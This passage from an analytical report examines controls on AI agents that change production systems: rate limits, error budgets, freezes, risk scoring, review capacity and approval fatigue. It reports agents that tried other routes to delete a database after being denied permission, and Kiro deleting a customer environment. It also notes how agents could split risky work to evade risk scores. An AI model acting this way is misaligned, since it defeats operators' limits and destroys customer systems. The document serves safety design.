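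A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 50 firms have old systems on which 20% of changes fail, and 50 have modern systems on which 5% fail. Forty of the firms with old systems have a board, compared with ten of those with modern systems. If boards have no effect, the average failure rate is 17% at firms with a board and 8% at firms without one. Even if boards prevented a quarter of failures, the rate at firms with a board would still be about 13%, and boards would look harmful in a survey.

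In *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) describe a statistical model they built at Meta to predict which code changes cause outages. Changes with more reviewers were riskier, as were changes to code with more thorough tests. This is probably because engineers sense which code is dangerous and examine it more closely, but still miss some faults. The team didn't want to deploy a model that seemed to justify less review, so it looked for other predictors that worked about as well.

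DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers in June and July 2025. Greater use of AI was associated with higher throughput, meaning that changes reached production faster and more often. It was also associated with higher instability, which combines the change failure rate with the share of deployments that are unplanned repairs after an incident. A year earlier, DORA had linked AI use to lower throughput and higher instability.

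DORA's survey can't establish its summary's claim that AI "increases" instability. In a more careful passage, quoted by the industry analyst firm RedMonk (2025), the report estimates that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more "will report" more instability. The survey therefore measures what people say about their deployments, and heavy users of AI may work on newer, less settled products or be quicker to notice its mistakes. The answers date from mid-2025, so they probably describe coding assistants more than agents that operate production systems.

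In May 2026 DORA published a report on the financial return from AI. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the report describes a dip in productivity for one to three months before output climbs. A personal blog post, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), says in DORA's model, the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. If releases also doubled, there would be 2.4 times as many failures.

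The same post reports 242% more incidents per pull request (a proposed code change) and nearly 60% more incidents a month. Both figures can be true of the same teams over the same period only if their pull requests fell by more than half, which would contradict the rise in throughput. The figures probably come from different measurements, and they are weak grounds for setting a limit on an agent.

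### Error budgets

A flat cap of 20 changes a day applies equally to a team whose changes almost never fail and a team that causes an outage every week. An error budget bases the limit on how reliable the service has been. The company sets a reliability target, decides how far it can tolerate falling short, and halts ordinary releases once failures reach that amount. Urgent repairs and security fixes usually continue.

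A service with an availability target of 99.9% over 30 days may be down for 0.1% of 43,200 minutes, or 43.2 minutes. Suppose it goes down for 12 minutes on day 3, 20 minutes on day 11 and 15 minutes on day 19. The third outage brings the total to 47 minutes, which exceeds the error budget, so releases stop. If the budget resets every 30 days, releases resume on day 31. If it always covers the latest 30 days, they resume on day 33, when the first outage no longer counts and the total drops to 35 minutes.

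A partial failure uses the budget more slowly. If 5% of requests fail, the full budget of 43.2 minutes lasts 14.4 hours, which gives people time to react. A target of 99.99% allows only 4.3 minutes of complete failure, and an engineer may take that long to log in.

An error budget can slow down an infrastructure agent with a bad record without anyone having to inspect every change. But it does so only after users have been affected, and a single change can use up the whole budget. Deleting backups uses none of the budget until someone needs them. Hardware faults also count against the budget, so an agent may have to stop because of a power cut it didn't cause.

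One remedy is a smaller allowance for each change. The agent might have to stop after any change that uses a quarter of the month's budget (10.8 minutes). It would still need a rate limit for faults that take hours to appear.

GitLab has a looser version of the same idea. It can lock production during "significant instability", but the procedure sets no numerical threshold and leaves people to decide what counts as significant.

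### Freezes and what they hold back

A release freeze sets the change-rate limit to zero, or close to it, for a fixed period. GitLab has two kinds, called soft and hard locks. Every weekend, a soft lock blocks the riskier infrastructure changes but still allows most deployments. A hard lock blocks everything except changes needed to deal with a serious incident, which require two people's approval. Hard locks last for 100 hours around US Thanksgiving and for more than 15 days at the end of the year, when few staff are available. Any other exception to a lock requires approval from a vice-president or a delegate.

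Meta used to block all code changes during holidays and other busy periods, and engineers complained that they couldn't even update internal tools that customers never saw. Meta then asked experts to list the most dangerous parts of its code and held only changes to those parts. This was still crude, because even correcting a comment counted as dangerous if the file was on the list.

The next step was to score the risk of each change. Meta links each outage to any code change that caused it, and its engineers fitted a model to these records. The model's inputs include whether an earlier change to the same file caused an outage, how much code the new change alters and whether the code belongs to a critical service. During a freeze, Meta holds any change that scores above a threshold. The engineer can make the change less risky, wait, give one of the accepted reasons for going ahead, or ask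 for an exception.

Mockus and colleagues tested these methods on past changes. The experts' list would have held back 27.3% of changes, including those behind 38.5% of the outages. A model that scored files would have caught the changes behind 56% of the outages while holding back the same share, and a model that scored each change as a whole would have caught those behind 60.8%.

Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, then tried language models. For their best one, they took a model that Meta had trained on its own code changes and trained it further on changes that had or hadn't caused serious incidents. The test used 181,052 changes from one part of Meta between July and early October 2023, of which 305 caused such incidents. The table below shows their percentages and the counts calculated from them.

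| Share of changes held | Incidents caught by the older statistical model | Incidents caught by the best language model | Changes held per incident caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (9,053) | 18.7% (57) | 26.2% (80) | 113 |
| 10% (18,105) | 27.9% (85) | 42.3% (129) | 140 |
| 50% (90,526) | 84.6% (258) | 88.5% (270) | 335 |

Holding 10% of changes at random would catch about 10% of incidents, so the language model caught roughly four times as many as chance would. It still held about 139 harmless changes for each harmful one. That may be acceptable over a weekend, but a permanent filter would send reviewers many false alarms. The language model also outperformed the older model in a second part of Meta whose changes it hadn't trained on.

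"Caught" means only that Meta would have held the change. If an engineer releases the same faulty code on Monday, the outage happens then. Mockus and colleagues accept this for weekend freezes, which are mainly meant to move outages to days when people are at work. A longer freeze prevents an outage only if someone uses the time to find the fault.

Those tests used old data, but Meta has also used the scores in live freezes. Over three busy days in July 2023, the file model held 26% of changes. Engineers successfully justified releasing about a third of those, so 17% of all changes waited, for at most three days. Mockus and colleagues report no outages in one place and no major outages in another. The second is more likely, because the part of Meta covered by the language-model test alone averaged more than three harmful changes a day that summer.

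In the winter freeze that began in November 2023, Meta held 16% of changes and let about a third of those through after engineers justified them. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more changes went in and outages fell by 52%, so outages per change fell by about two thirds.

This is an impressive result, but there was no comparison group, and two winters can differ in traffic, staffing and testing. The fall is also larger than the scores alone should have produced. In the test on past data, replacing the experts' list with the best statistical model reduced missed outages by about 36%, with 27.3% of changes held. The winter freeze held fewer changes than that. Something else probably helped, though the figures make it unlikely that the scores caused serious harm.

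Meta (2025) later reported that during an event in 2024 it let in over 10,000 changes that a freeze would once have blocked, with "minimal production impact". It says risk scores have helped it eliminate major code freezes, but doesn't say how many outages occurred during the event. The anonymous company in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) also says it has moved from freezes to managing the risk of each change individually. That company may be Meta, since the two use very similar vocabulary, so its account shouldn't count as independent support.

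Amazon's Prime Video is at an earlier stage. It still blocks all changes during live events, according to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026). In an offline test, 92.6% of the changes that its model flagged were risky, and the model found 78.8% of the risky ones. The 92.6% figure depends heavily on the share of risky changes in the test data. If half were risky, the model wrongly flagged about 6% of the safe ones, and at the rate of harmful changes in Meta's data, only about 2% of its warnings would be correct. Prime Video planned to run the model alongside live events next, without letting it decide anything.

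### Risk scores for an agent's changes

Meta already applies its scores to changes from AI and other automated tools. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a system that lets low-risk changes into the codebase automatically. A change from an approved automated procedure qualifies if its score is in the safer half of all changes. Changes from other AI tools and bots must be among the safest 20%, and changes by people among the safest 5% by default. The looser rule for approved procedures is reasonable if people have examined each one beforehand, but the safer half contained 35 of the 305 harmful changes in the 2023 test.

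Risk scores developed for people's changes may be inaccurate for an agent's. One version of Meta's statistical model uses the number of changes the author has made before, since experienced engineers tend to cause fewer outages. An agent that has made 50,000 changes could be scored as the company's most experienced engineer, even just after its supplier has replaced the model it runs on. Meta's models also give higher risk scores to changes that affect many files, so an agent that splits a dangerous job into small changes may get a low score for each, as in the database migration described earlier.

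Infrastructure agents mostly restart servers and edit configuration rather than write code. Configuration changes are another large cause of Meta's outages. In 2025, Meta said it had models for some of these changes but that this work was less advanced. A risk score may not be practical at all for an operator without records like Meta's of which change caused which outage.

### When a limit makes each release larger

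Every control in this section can backfire by making releases larger, if people or agents keep writing changes while releases wait. When a larger release breaks something, engineers have more changes to examine, and a rollback removes more good work.

Suppose each change has a 1% chance of containing a fault, independently of the others.

| Changes in one release | Chance of at least one fault | Tests needed to find a single fault | Good changes lost in a rollback |
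|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | Up to 4 | 9 |
| 50 | 39% | Up to 6 | 49 |

To find which change caused a fault, engineers install half of the changes, check whether the fault appears, and repeat the process with whichever half contains it. If each test takes half an hour, finding the fault among 50 changes takes up to three hours. Releasing the changes together doesn't alter the total number of faults, but each fault lasts longer than it would if the changes were released separately. Faults that arise only when two changes interact are even harder to find, because halving may separate the pair and make the fault disappear.

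This reasoning is better evidence for small releases than the surveys are, because it doesn't depend on which firms choose to release often. It applies to an agent that writes code. If the agent produces 50 changes a day and the limit is five releases a day, each release will average ten changes unless the agent slows down. A limit on the number of releases also creates an incentive to put more changes in each one.

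Holiday freezes can create a larger backlog with agents than with people, because people write less code over the holidays. Agents that kept producing 20 changes a day through GitLab's year-end lock would have about 300 waiting on 5 January. Annealing, Google's system for bringing production into line with a written description, can also make large changes at once. If engineers edit the description ten times while a change waits, production moves from the first version straight to the last.

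The objection doesn't apply to tasks that stay separate. An agent with twenty restarts in its queue can still do them one at a time. The objection also doesn't apply to a limit on how fast one change spreads. If an agent installs a new setting on 20 servers an hour, the limit doesn't make the change any larger, and any fault is easier to locate because the first few servers fail while the rest still work.

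An operator can also avoid the problem by limiting how much work the agent prepares. If an agent writes 50 changes a day and may release only 20, the queue grows by 30 a day, to 300 after ten days. A company would hesitate to leave human programmers idle until the queue shrank, but an idle agent costs little, so the operator can make it stop writing once 40 changes are waiting and release them separately, oldest first. The operator also needs to cap the size of each change, or the agent may combine several into one. At 20 releases a day, a queue of 40 means a two-day wait, so urgent security fixes need a way to skip the queue.

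## How many changes people can review and understand

An operator can make an agent stop once a set number of changes are waiting for review, but the right number depends on how many changes people can review in a day and how carefully they do it. The most detailed evidence comes from programmers reviewing code written largely by AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company for 28 months, as the number of proposed changes roughly tripled.

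### A company that doubled its output

The company, which the study doesn't name, sells software to businesses and has several hundred people in research and development. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure was the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged into the shared codebase per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use.

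The data cover 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that affected everyone at once, such as a holiday, but not the effect of developers choosing when to start. If a developer took up AI in the month she moved to an easier project, the estimated effect of AI would include the effect of the easier project.

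Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. In the study's main estimate, AI use at April 2026 levels accounts for only a 1.46-fold increase, and two stricter methods gave smaller effects that could be due to chance. Reviewers had to handle all the extra pull requests, whatever the cause. Total volume rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

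| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

There were 310 pull requests after the increase for every 100 before it. If the shares in the table apply to those totals, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, mostly because more people were reviewing. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase, but silently approved roughly twice as many after it. Although a silent approval can follow a careful reading, most of the additional ones probably did not.

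The median pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61, and the average developer changed 12,505 lines a month, up from 5,246.

Review took longer where it still happened. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer, adjusted for size, to go from first human review to merge or closure than the same author's other work in the same month. They drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. Among merged pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the increase, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026. The same threshold for all merged pull requests peaked near 66 hours and then fell because the company kept up by letting more of them bypass human reviewers.

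He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier ones fell slightly. Authors were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature.

Merge and revert rates are weak measures of safety. A merge rate is of little use once reviewers have become lenient, and a revert happens only after someone notices a fault. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold at April 2026 usage, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They had no records of outages and say they can't rule out harm to quality. They studied one company, which had generous AI budgets and many new codebases, and they regard its rise in output as an upper bound for the industry.

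Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports worse results, using data that Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Merges without review rose 31%. He and colleagues couldn't measure incidents, but in the Faros AI data, incidents per pull request rose 243%, though this is probably the same finding that *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* reported.

### Why queues lengthen before reviewers reach capacity

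Basic queueing theory shows why a reviewer who can examine ten changes an hour can't comfortably handle nine and a half. Suppose she can review *μ* changes an hour and agents send her *λ* an hour, at random times. Let *W* be the average time between a change's arrival and the end of its review, and *L* the average number of changes waiting or under review.

Over a long period, *L* = *λW*. If eight changes arrive each hour and each stays for half an hour, there will be four present on average. A newly arrived change therefore finds *L* others ahead of it on average. Each of these takes 1/*μ* hours, and so does the new one, which gives *W* = (*L* + 1)/*μ*. Replacing *L* with *λW* and rearranging gives

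*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*).

| Changes arriving per hour, with capacity for 10 | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average number present | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 4 | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 19 | 2 hours |
| 9.9 | 99% | 99 | 10 hours |
| 12 | 100% | Grows by 2 an hour | No stable average |

For a reviewer who can handle ten changes an hour, going from eight arrivals an hour to 9.5 adds less than a fifth to the work but quadruples the delay, because she can't save idle time at ten o'clock for a rush at eleven. After a rush, she can reduce the backlog by two changes an hour if eight are arriving, but by only half a change an hour if 9.5 are, so the backlog is still there when the next rush begins. At 12 arrivals an hour, she falls another 16 changes behind every eight-hour day.

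The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Changes arrive independently of one another, at a steady average rate.
- Review times vary widely around their average, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution.
- One reviewer takes the changes in order, and nobody withdraws any.
- She works at the same speed and with the same care however long the queue is.
- The process has run long enough to settle down, which can take weeks of working time at 9.5 an hour.

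Agents that react to the same alert will break the first assumption by sending changes in bursts, which makes queues longer. Queues are shorter when reviews take similar amounts of time. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average time at 9.5 arrivals an hour would be a little over one hour instead of two. This is another reason to keep changes small and similar in size, although the average time would still rise steeply near capacity.

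### Setting a cap on agents from review capacity

By the same formula, if an operator wants changes to finish review within an average of *T* hours, agents may send at most *μ* − 1/*T* changes an hour. If the reviewer can complete ten reviews an hour and the target is one hour, the cap is nine changes an hour. If each agent produces 1.5 changes an hour, the reviewer can support six agents.

Under realistic conditions, some changes need rework, so a reviewer can support fewer agents. Suppose each review has a one-in-four chance of sending the change back for another attempt. Each change then needs 1.33 reviews on average, which lowers the cap on new changes to 6.75 an hour, and the reviewer can support only four agents.

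Night work has a larger effect. The reviewer can examine 80 changes in an eight-hour day, while two agents working around the clock at 1.5 changes an hour each produce 72. She can keep up with the daily total, but 48 changes will be waiting when she arrives in the morning. New ones keep coming at three an hour, so she needs almost seven hours to clear the queue.

Limiting the queue itself is simpler. If agents stop whenever ten changes are waiting, a change should wait about an hour of the reviewer's working time, whether the others arrived in a burst or evenly. Engineers call this backpressure. Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, recommends it for programmers who run several coding agents at once. He says the number of agents should match the rate at which one person can properly review their work, which he thinks is a low single digit for most people. He also finds that reviewing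 four agents' work in one sitting takes less effort than returning to each separately, because he has to rebuild his understanding of the task after every switch. Osmani is describing his own experience, and the right number surely differs between restarts and database migrations.

This arithmetic fails if reviewers speed up by reading less. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people coped with the load by commenting on a smaller share of changes and skipping others. An operator who tracked only queue length would think the system was healthy. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for review coverage and depth as well as output, and to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review.

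### What people catch when they approve action after action

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked users by default before running a command or modifying a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports a count in which users approved 93% of these requests. The figure had risen to 97% by August 2026, when Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that a classifier, software that judges whether each command is dangerous, would take over most approvals on several Anthropic plans.

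A high approval rate could mean that reviewers are careless or that most of the commands are safe. If 97% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. Both explanations are also possible for the approval boards at financial firms, which passed over 90% of major changes. To tell them apart, someone has to send reviewers commands already known to be dangerous and count how many they stop.

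In a test run by Anthropic, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and a classifier stopped 937 (89%), according to Hyrax. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests.

The decline is consistent with fatigue, though it is more troubling that even fresh reviewers missed about five in six dangerous commands. Limiting each person to 20 requests a day would prevent most of the decline, but review would still be a very weak control. Perhaps reviewers can't judge a single command without seeing its context.

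Having a person review the commands the classifier lets through would add little. The classifier missed 116 of the commands. If people caught 13.6% of those, they would stop about 16 more and leave 100. This estimate is probably optimistic, because commands the classifier misses are likely to be harder for people to catch too.

One reason for caution about the comparison is that Anthropic tested its own product and benefits when customers let the agent run for longer. A classifier's catch rate also means little without its false alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. Anthropic says that auto mode users at its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests, but these customers chose to turn it on and may already have differed from the others. If the classifier blocks three commands in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to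 asking the user. A person then decides what happens next, as with the throttle in European trading law.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, against 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than safety, but they show that users read the plans. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve fewer steps one by one and interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting depends on a programmer watching the screen, so it doesn't work for an infrastructure agent that restarts servers in the middle of the night.

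Long before language models, psychologists studied automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it enough. Research from 1997 and 2004 that He and colleagues cite describes how people come to rely too heavily on automation when they can't keep up with what they supervise. These findings make the pattern at their company less surprising, although they didn't measure how many faults reviewers missed at different speeds or sizes of change.

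### Approving changes without understanding the system

A reviewer can approve every change correctly and still not know how the system works. If ten engineers each approve 30 sound changes in a week, they may all be unaware that two services now depend on the same database. When that database fails, the engineer who has to repair it may first have to find out which services depend on it.

Software architect Chris Richardson calls this gap between what a system does and what its team knows about it "cognitive debt". *Speed limits, GenAI coding agents and Autobahns* (Richardson, 2026) argues that a team can choose how fast its agents work, contrary to the usual assumption that people must keep up with whatever agents produce. Richardson suggests that agents work fast on well-tested code that few other parts of the program depend on, and slowly on the core of the business, tightly connected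 code and designs without precedent. A team should slow down and review when it can't be confident that the agent's output will be correct.

This applies quite well to infrastructure. An operator could let an agent restart interchangeable web servers at a high rate but set a low limit on changes to the service that checks users' permissions. A single limit for the whole system would be too high for the permission service or too low for the web servers. Richardson offers no measurements, so the operator would have to find the actual speeds by experience.

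In *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down* (2026), Mario Zechner, who built the agent framework Pi, argues that people and agents both make small mistakes, such as duplicating existing code, but a person can add only so many in a day and usually cleans up once the mess becomes painful. A group of agents has no such limit. Each agent sees only part of the code, so it misses what others have written and adds more duplication, which makes the code harder for the next agent to search. By the time someone notices, the agents can't repair it either. Zechner advises programmers to cap an agent's daily output at what they can review and to write the architecture by hand.

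Zechner admits that his evidence is anecdotal, but the mechanism is plausible, and part of it applies to infrastructure agents. For example, one agent may add a workaround for a slow service, and another may build a second workaround that relies on the first. In a post also called *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, Willison (2026) agrees with Zechner about the danger but doubts that writing by hand is the best remedy. He wants a new balance between speed and careful thought.

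*Agents Don't Need to Slow Down. They Need to Learn* (Bob, 2026), a reply published the same day, argues for better checks instead of speed limits. Its stated author is Bob, an AI agent that runs on the gptme framework. The reply compares the problem to that of a growing engineering team, where a company with 50 engineers builds automated tests and review procedures rather than telling everyone to work slowly. Bob's setup runs more than ten automatic checks on each code submission, and a language model grades every session. The setup also has over 130 written lessons from past failures, and software inserts each one into Bob's instructions when it looks relevant.

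The figures are self-reported, and the post gives inconsistent periods for the same 1,700 sessions, five months in one place and the time since November 2024 in another. It also reports that 25% of sessions were blocked and mentions a lesson for when the agent is waiting for reviews, so people evidently still limit its pace. As Zechner had already pointed out, the main difficulty with written lessons is that someone first has to observe the mistake.

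Checks and speed limits can partly replace each other as ways to reduce faults. The number of faults that reach production is roughly the number of changes, times the share that are faulty, times the share of faulty ones that the checks miss. If agents make 100 changes a day, 5% are faulty, and the checks catch 80% of those, one fault a day gets through. If the agents make three times as many changes, three faults a day get through, and the checks would have to catch about 93% to bring that back to one. A team that can improve its checks that much doesn't need to slow its agents down to keep faults from rising.

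A change can pass its tests without anyone understanding it. An engineer can consult good records during an outage, but she has to know what to look for, and a log of 2,000 agent actions takes time to read while customers are waiting. The case for letting agents make changes faster than people can understand them therefore depends on agents being able to repair nearly every failure themselves, including failures that other agents caused.

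### What a checkpoint would need to contain

A synchronisation checkpoint is supposed to restore this understanding, which a stop with an Approve button at the end would not do. Suppose that agents made 300 changes in a week: 280 restarts, 15 version upgrades and five new connections between services. A reviewer who scrolls through 300 entries will probably miss the five that matter. A useful checkpoint might go as follows:

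1. The agents stop, except for emergency repairs, so that the system doesn't change while people study it.
2. Software compares the system with its state at the last review and shows the differences in components, connections, permissions and data.
3. The team examines the new connections one by one and the routine changes as a group. If 200 of the 280 restarts were of the same program, it has a fault that nobody has repaired.
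4. Engineers explain, without an agent's help, what would happen if a particular database failed and how they would recover. They then try at least one of their answers on a test copy.
5. The agents resume once the answers hold up. If an answer turns out to be wrong, the team corrects its records and finds out why.

The fourth step matters most because engineers can answer its questions incorrectly, which exposes gaps in their understanding. Without it, the team might look at a diagram for ten minutes and mistakenly feel well informed. The company can also track over time what share of these questions engineers answer correctly.

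A weekly four-hour checkpoint would idle the agents for about 2% of the week. If four engineers took part, it would also take 16 hours of their time, which would probably cost more than the idle agents. Frequent checkpoints would be much more expensive. Agents should stop between tasks, so that none halts halfway through a migration.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of a checkpoint like this. The open questions listed by He and colleagues include how much a person must understand before code ships. A company could run a trial by randomly assigning teams to work with or without weekly checkpoints, letting agents make similar numbers of changes for three months, and then introducing the same faults into test copies of each team's system. If the teams with checkpoints found and repaired the faults no faster, that would support the Google engineers' view that preserving manual skills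 is counterproductive. If they were much faster, that would support Hochstein's fear about engineers who face an unfamiliar system during an outage.

### The case for removing human review

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, doubts that human approval deserves its reputation. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* recounts his interview with The Register on the subject. People are inconsistent, he said, and someone who has to approve an agent's actions repeatedly will do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one. He compared this with a hospital emergency room, where a new nurse responds to every alarm but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms and eventually leaves a real emergency unanswered.

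Amazon's alternative is "accountability end to end". Every agent has its own identity, and the logs record which person it acted for. Whoever deploys an agent is responsible for any outage it causes, even through a script that the agent wrote itself. Amazon also restricts what agents can do in three layers: fixed rules against destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower permissions generated for each task.

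These measures are not foolproof, as The Next Web notes. Brandwine described agents that had to upgrade a database and kept trying to delete and recreate it. When they were denied permission to delete it, they looked for another way to do the same thing. He said results improved dramatically when Amazon told the agent why the action was forbidden and that it must not affect production, but he gave no figures. An explanation, like any limit written into an agent's instructions, is weak on its own, so the fixed rules still have to cover the other ways of destroying the data.

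Accountability encourages people to deploy agents carefully because they fear being blamed after something goes wrong. But it only works if the responsible person could have known better. An engineer whose agent makes 500 changes overnight can't foresee the effect of each, so she will learn little from being blamed for one of them, except to use fewer agents.

The Next Web says that Google, Microsoft and IBM agree with Amazon, but their positions differ. A Google Cloud executive described AI-led cyber defence with human oversight. Microsoft's chief executive wants companies to build their accumulated judgement into AI systems. IBM called for human accountability at every stage of development and warned that putting a person in the loop can become "liability laundering", which is an objection to using reviewers as scapegoats.

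Some companies have already dropped much of their human review. Anthropic says teams at Adobe, Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health use auto mode by default in production, so a classifier decides on most commands, though people may still review the finished code. The company that He and colleagues studied went further by reducing human review of the code itself. By April 2026, about 79% of its pull requests had no written comment from a human reviewer, and AI reviewers covered 84%. Late in the study, the company began to approve some pull requests automatically. He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate AI reviewers.

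Hembree (2026) points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon has a commercial interest here. It sells the services on which customers run agents, and customers will run fewer agents if a person has to approve each step. Amazon's own practice also does not fully match Brandwine's argument. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the company added senior-engineer reviews for AI-assisted changes after a series of incidents.

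Anthropic's test supports Brandwine's most direct argument, that people are poor at approving a long stream of small actions. But his hospital example is about how often alarms sound. A nurse who hears two alarms a day, both real, has no reason to stop responding. Removing most approval requests would leave people more time for the few decisions that need them, such as whether to let an agent delete a database or whether the team still understands the system well enough to repair it.

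## Amazon's outages of 2025 and 2026 and its 90-day reset

Amazon, where Brandwine works, had several outages between October 2025 and March 2026 and responded to some of them by adding the kind of human approval he distrusts. The first outage began with a fault in conventional automation and involved no AI model.

### The DynamoDB outage

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, which turns a name into the network addresses of machines that can take the request. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each AWS region. These records change whenever AWS adds capacity or hardware fails, so software has to keep them up to date.

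AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two parts of this software. A Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers that should receive traffic for each DNS entry. Three Enactors put the plans into effect. They run independently in separate locations so that the work continues if one of them fails. On the night of 19 October 2025, two Enactors in the northern Virginia region interfered with each other. With invented plan numbers, the sequence was as follows:

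1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the plan in use and starts to apply it, but runs into unusual delays.
2. The Planner keeps writing new plans, and Enactor B quickly applies plan 120 to every entry.
3. B starts its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than 120.
4. A finally reaches DynamoDB's main entry for the region and writes plan 100 over plan 120. It doesn't check the plan's age again.
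5. B deletes plan 100 as obsolete, which removes every address from the main entry.

The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs that used the main entry couldn't open new connections to DynamoDB in that region. Engineers traced the problem to DNS in 50 minutes and had restored all the records by 2:25 a.m.

A limit on the number of changes would not have helped, because a single deletion emptied the entry. A concurrency limit might have helped, because A and B would never have overlapped if only one Enactor at a time could apply a plan and clean up after it. But a stalled Enactor would then hold up the other two, and AWS runs three to avoid such delays. It would be simpler to check the plan's age at the moment of writing and to refuse any deletion that leaves an entry without addresses. AWS promised to fix the fault and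 add protections against incorrect plans, but did not describe the protections.

### Automation that prolonged the outage

The region took almost 12 more hours to recover, partly because other automation reacted badly to the first failure. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, can start new ones only on physical servers that hold a current "lease" with its management software. The software renews leases by checking each server every few minutes. Those checks needed DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage.

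When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew the leases across its whole fleet. There were so many servers that attempts expired before the software could finish them, and it then queued new ones. If an attempt expires after five minutes and the queue is ten minutes long, every attempt fails and the queue never gets shorter. AWS had no procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the management servers, which cleared their queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease. The rate limit seems to have made the repair possible, although rate limits usually delay repairs and the restarts also helped.

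The load balancers failed next. Network settings were slow to reach new virtual machines, and a health checker tested some of them before their settings arrived. The same machine could fail one check and pass the next, so automation kept removing machines from service and putting them back. This overloaded the health checker, which triggered automatic failovers that took capacity out of service in whole zones (separate groups of data centres within a region). AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 engineers switched off automatic failover. The healthy machines returned to service and the connection errors stopped, which is unusually direct evidence that the automation was removing capacity it should have kept.

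AWS's remedies include a "velocity control mechanism" that would limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover. AWS describes a limit on the amount of capacity removed, not on the speed of removal as the name suggests, and it doesn't give a number.

Suppose a load balancer has nine machines spread evenly over three zones and needs five of them to carry its traffic. If failover removes two zones, the remaining three machines are overloaded. A cap that let failover remove at most a third of the machines would leave six in service. But if the two zones really have failed, the cap would keep three broken machines in use, and about half of all requests would go to them. The right cap therefore depends on how often health checks are wrong.

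Another remedy limits the work entering EC2's network-update system according to the length of the queue, which is a form of backpressure. AWS also disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide. This is close to a synchronisation checkpoint, because the automation had to stay off until people had corrected the fault. The summary doesn't give a date for turning the automation back on or explain how AWS updated the records in the meantime.

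### Kiro and the deleted environment

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to change a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to four people who spoke to the Financial Times. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the newspaper's account. AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer and gave it the same permissions. The engineer also didn't need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

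Amazon confirmed the outage to Reuters but disputed the cause. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. In its public statement, Amazon blamed "user error", a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It received no customer inquiries about the interruption, which it called brief without saying how long it lasted. Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, and the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

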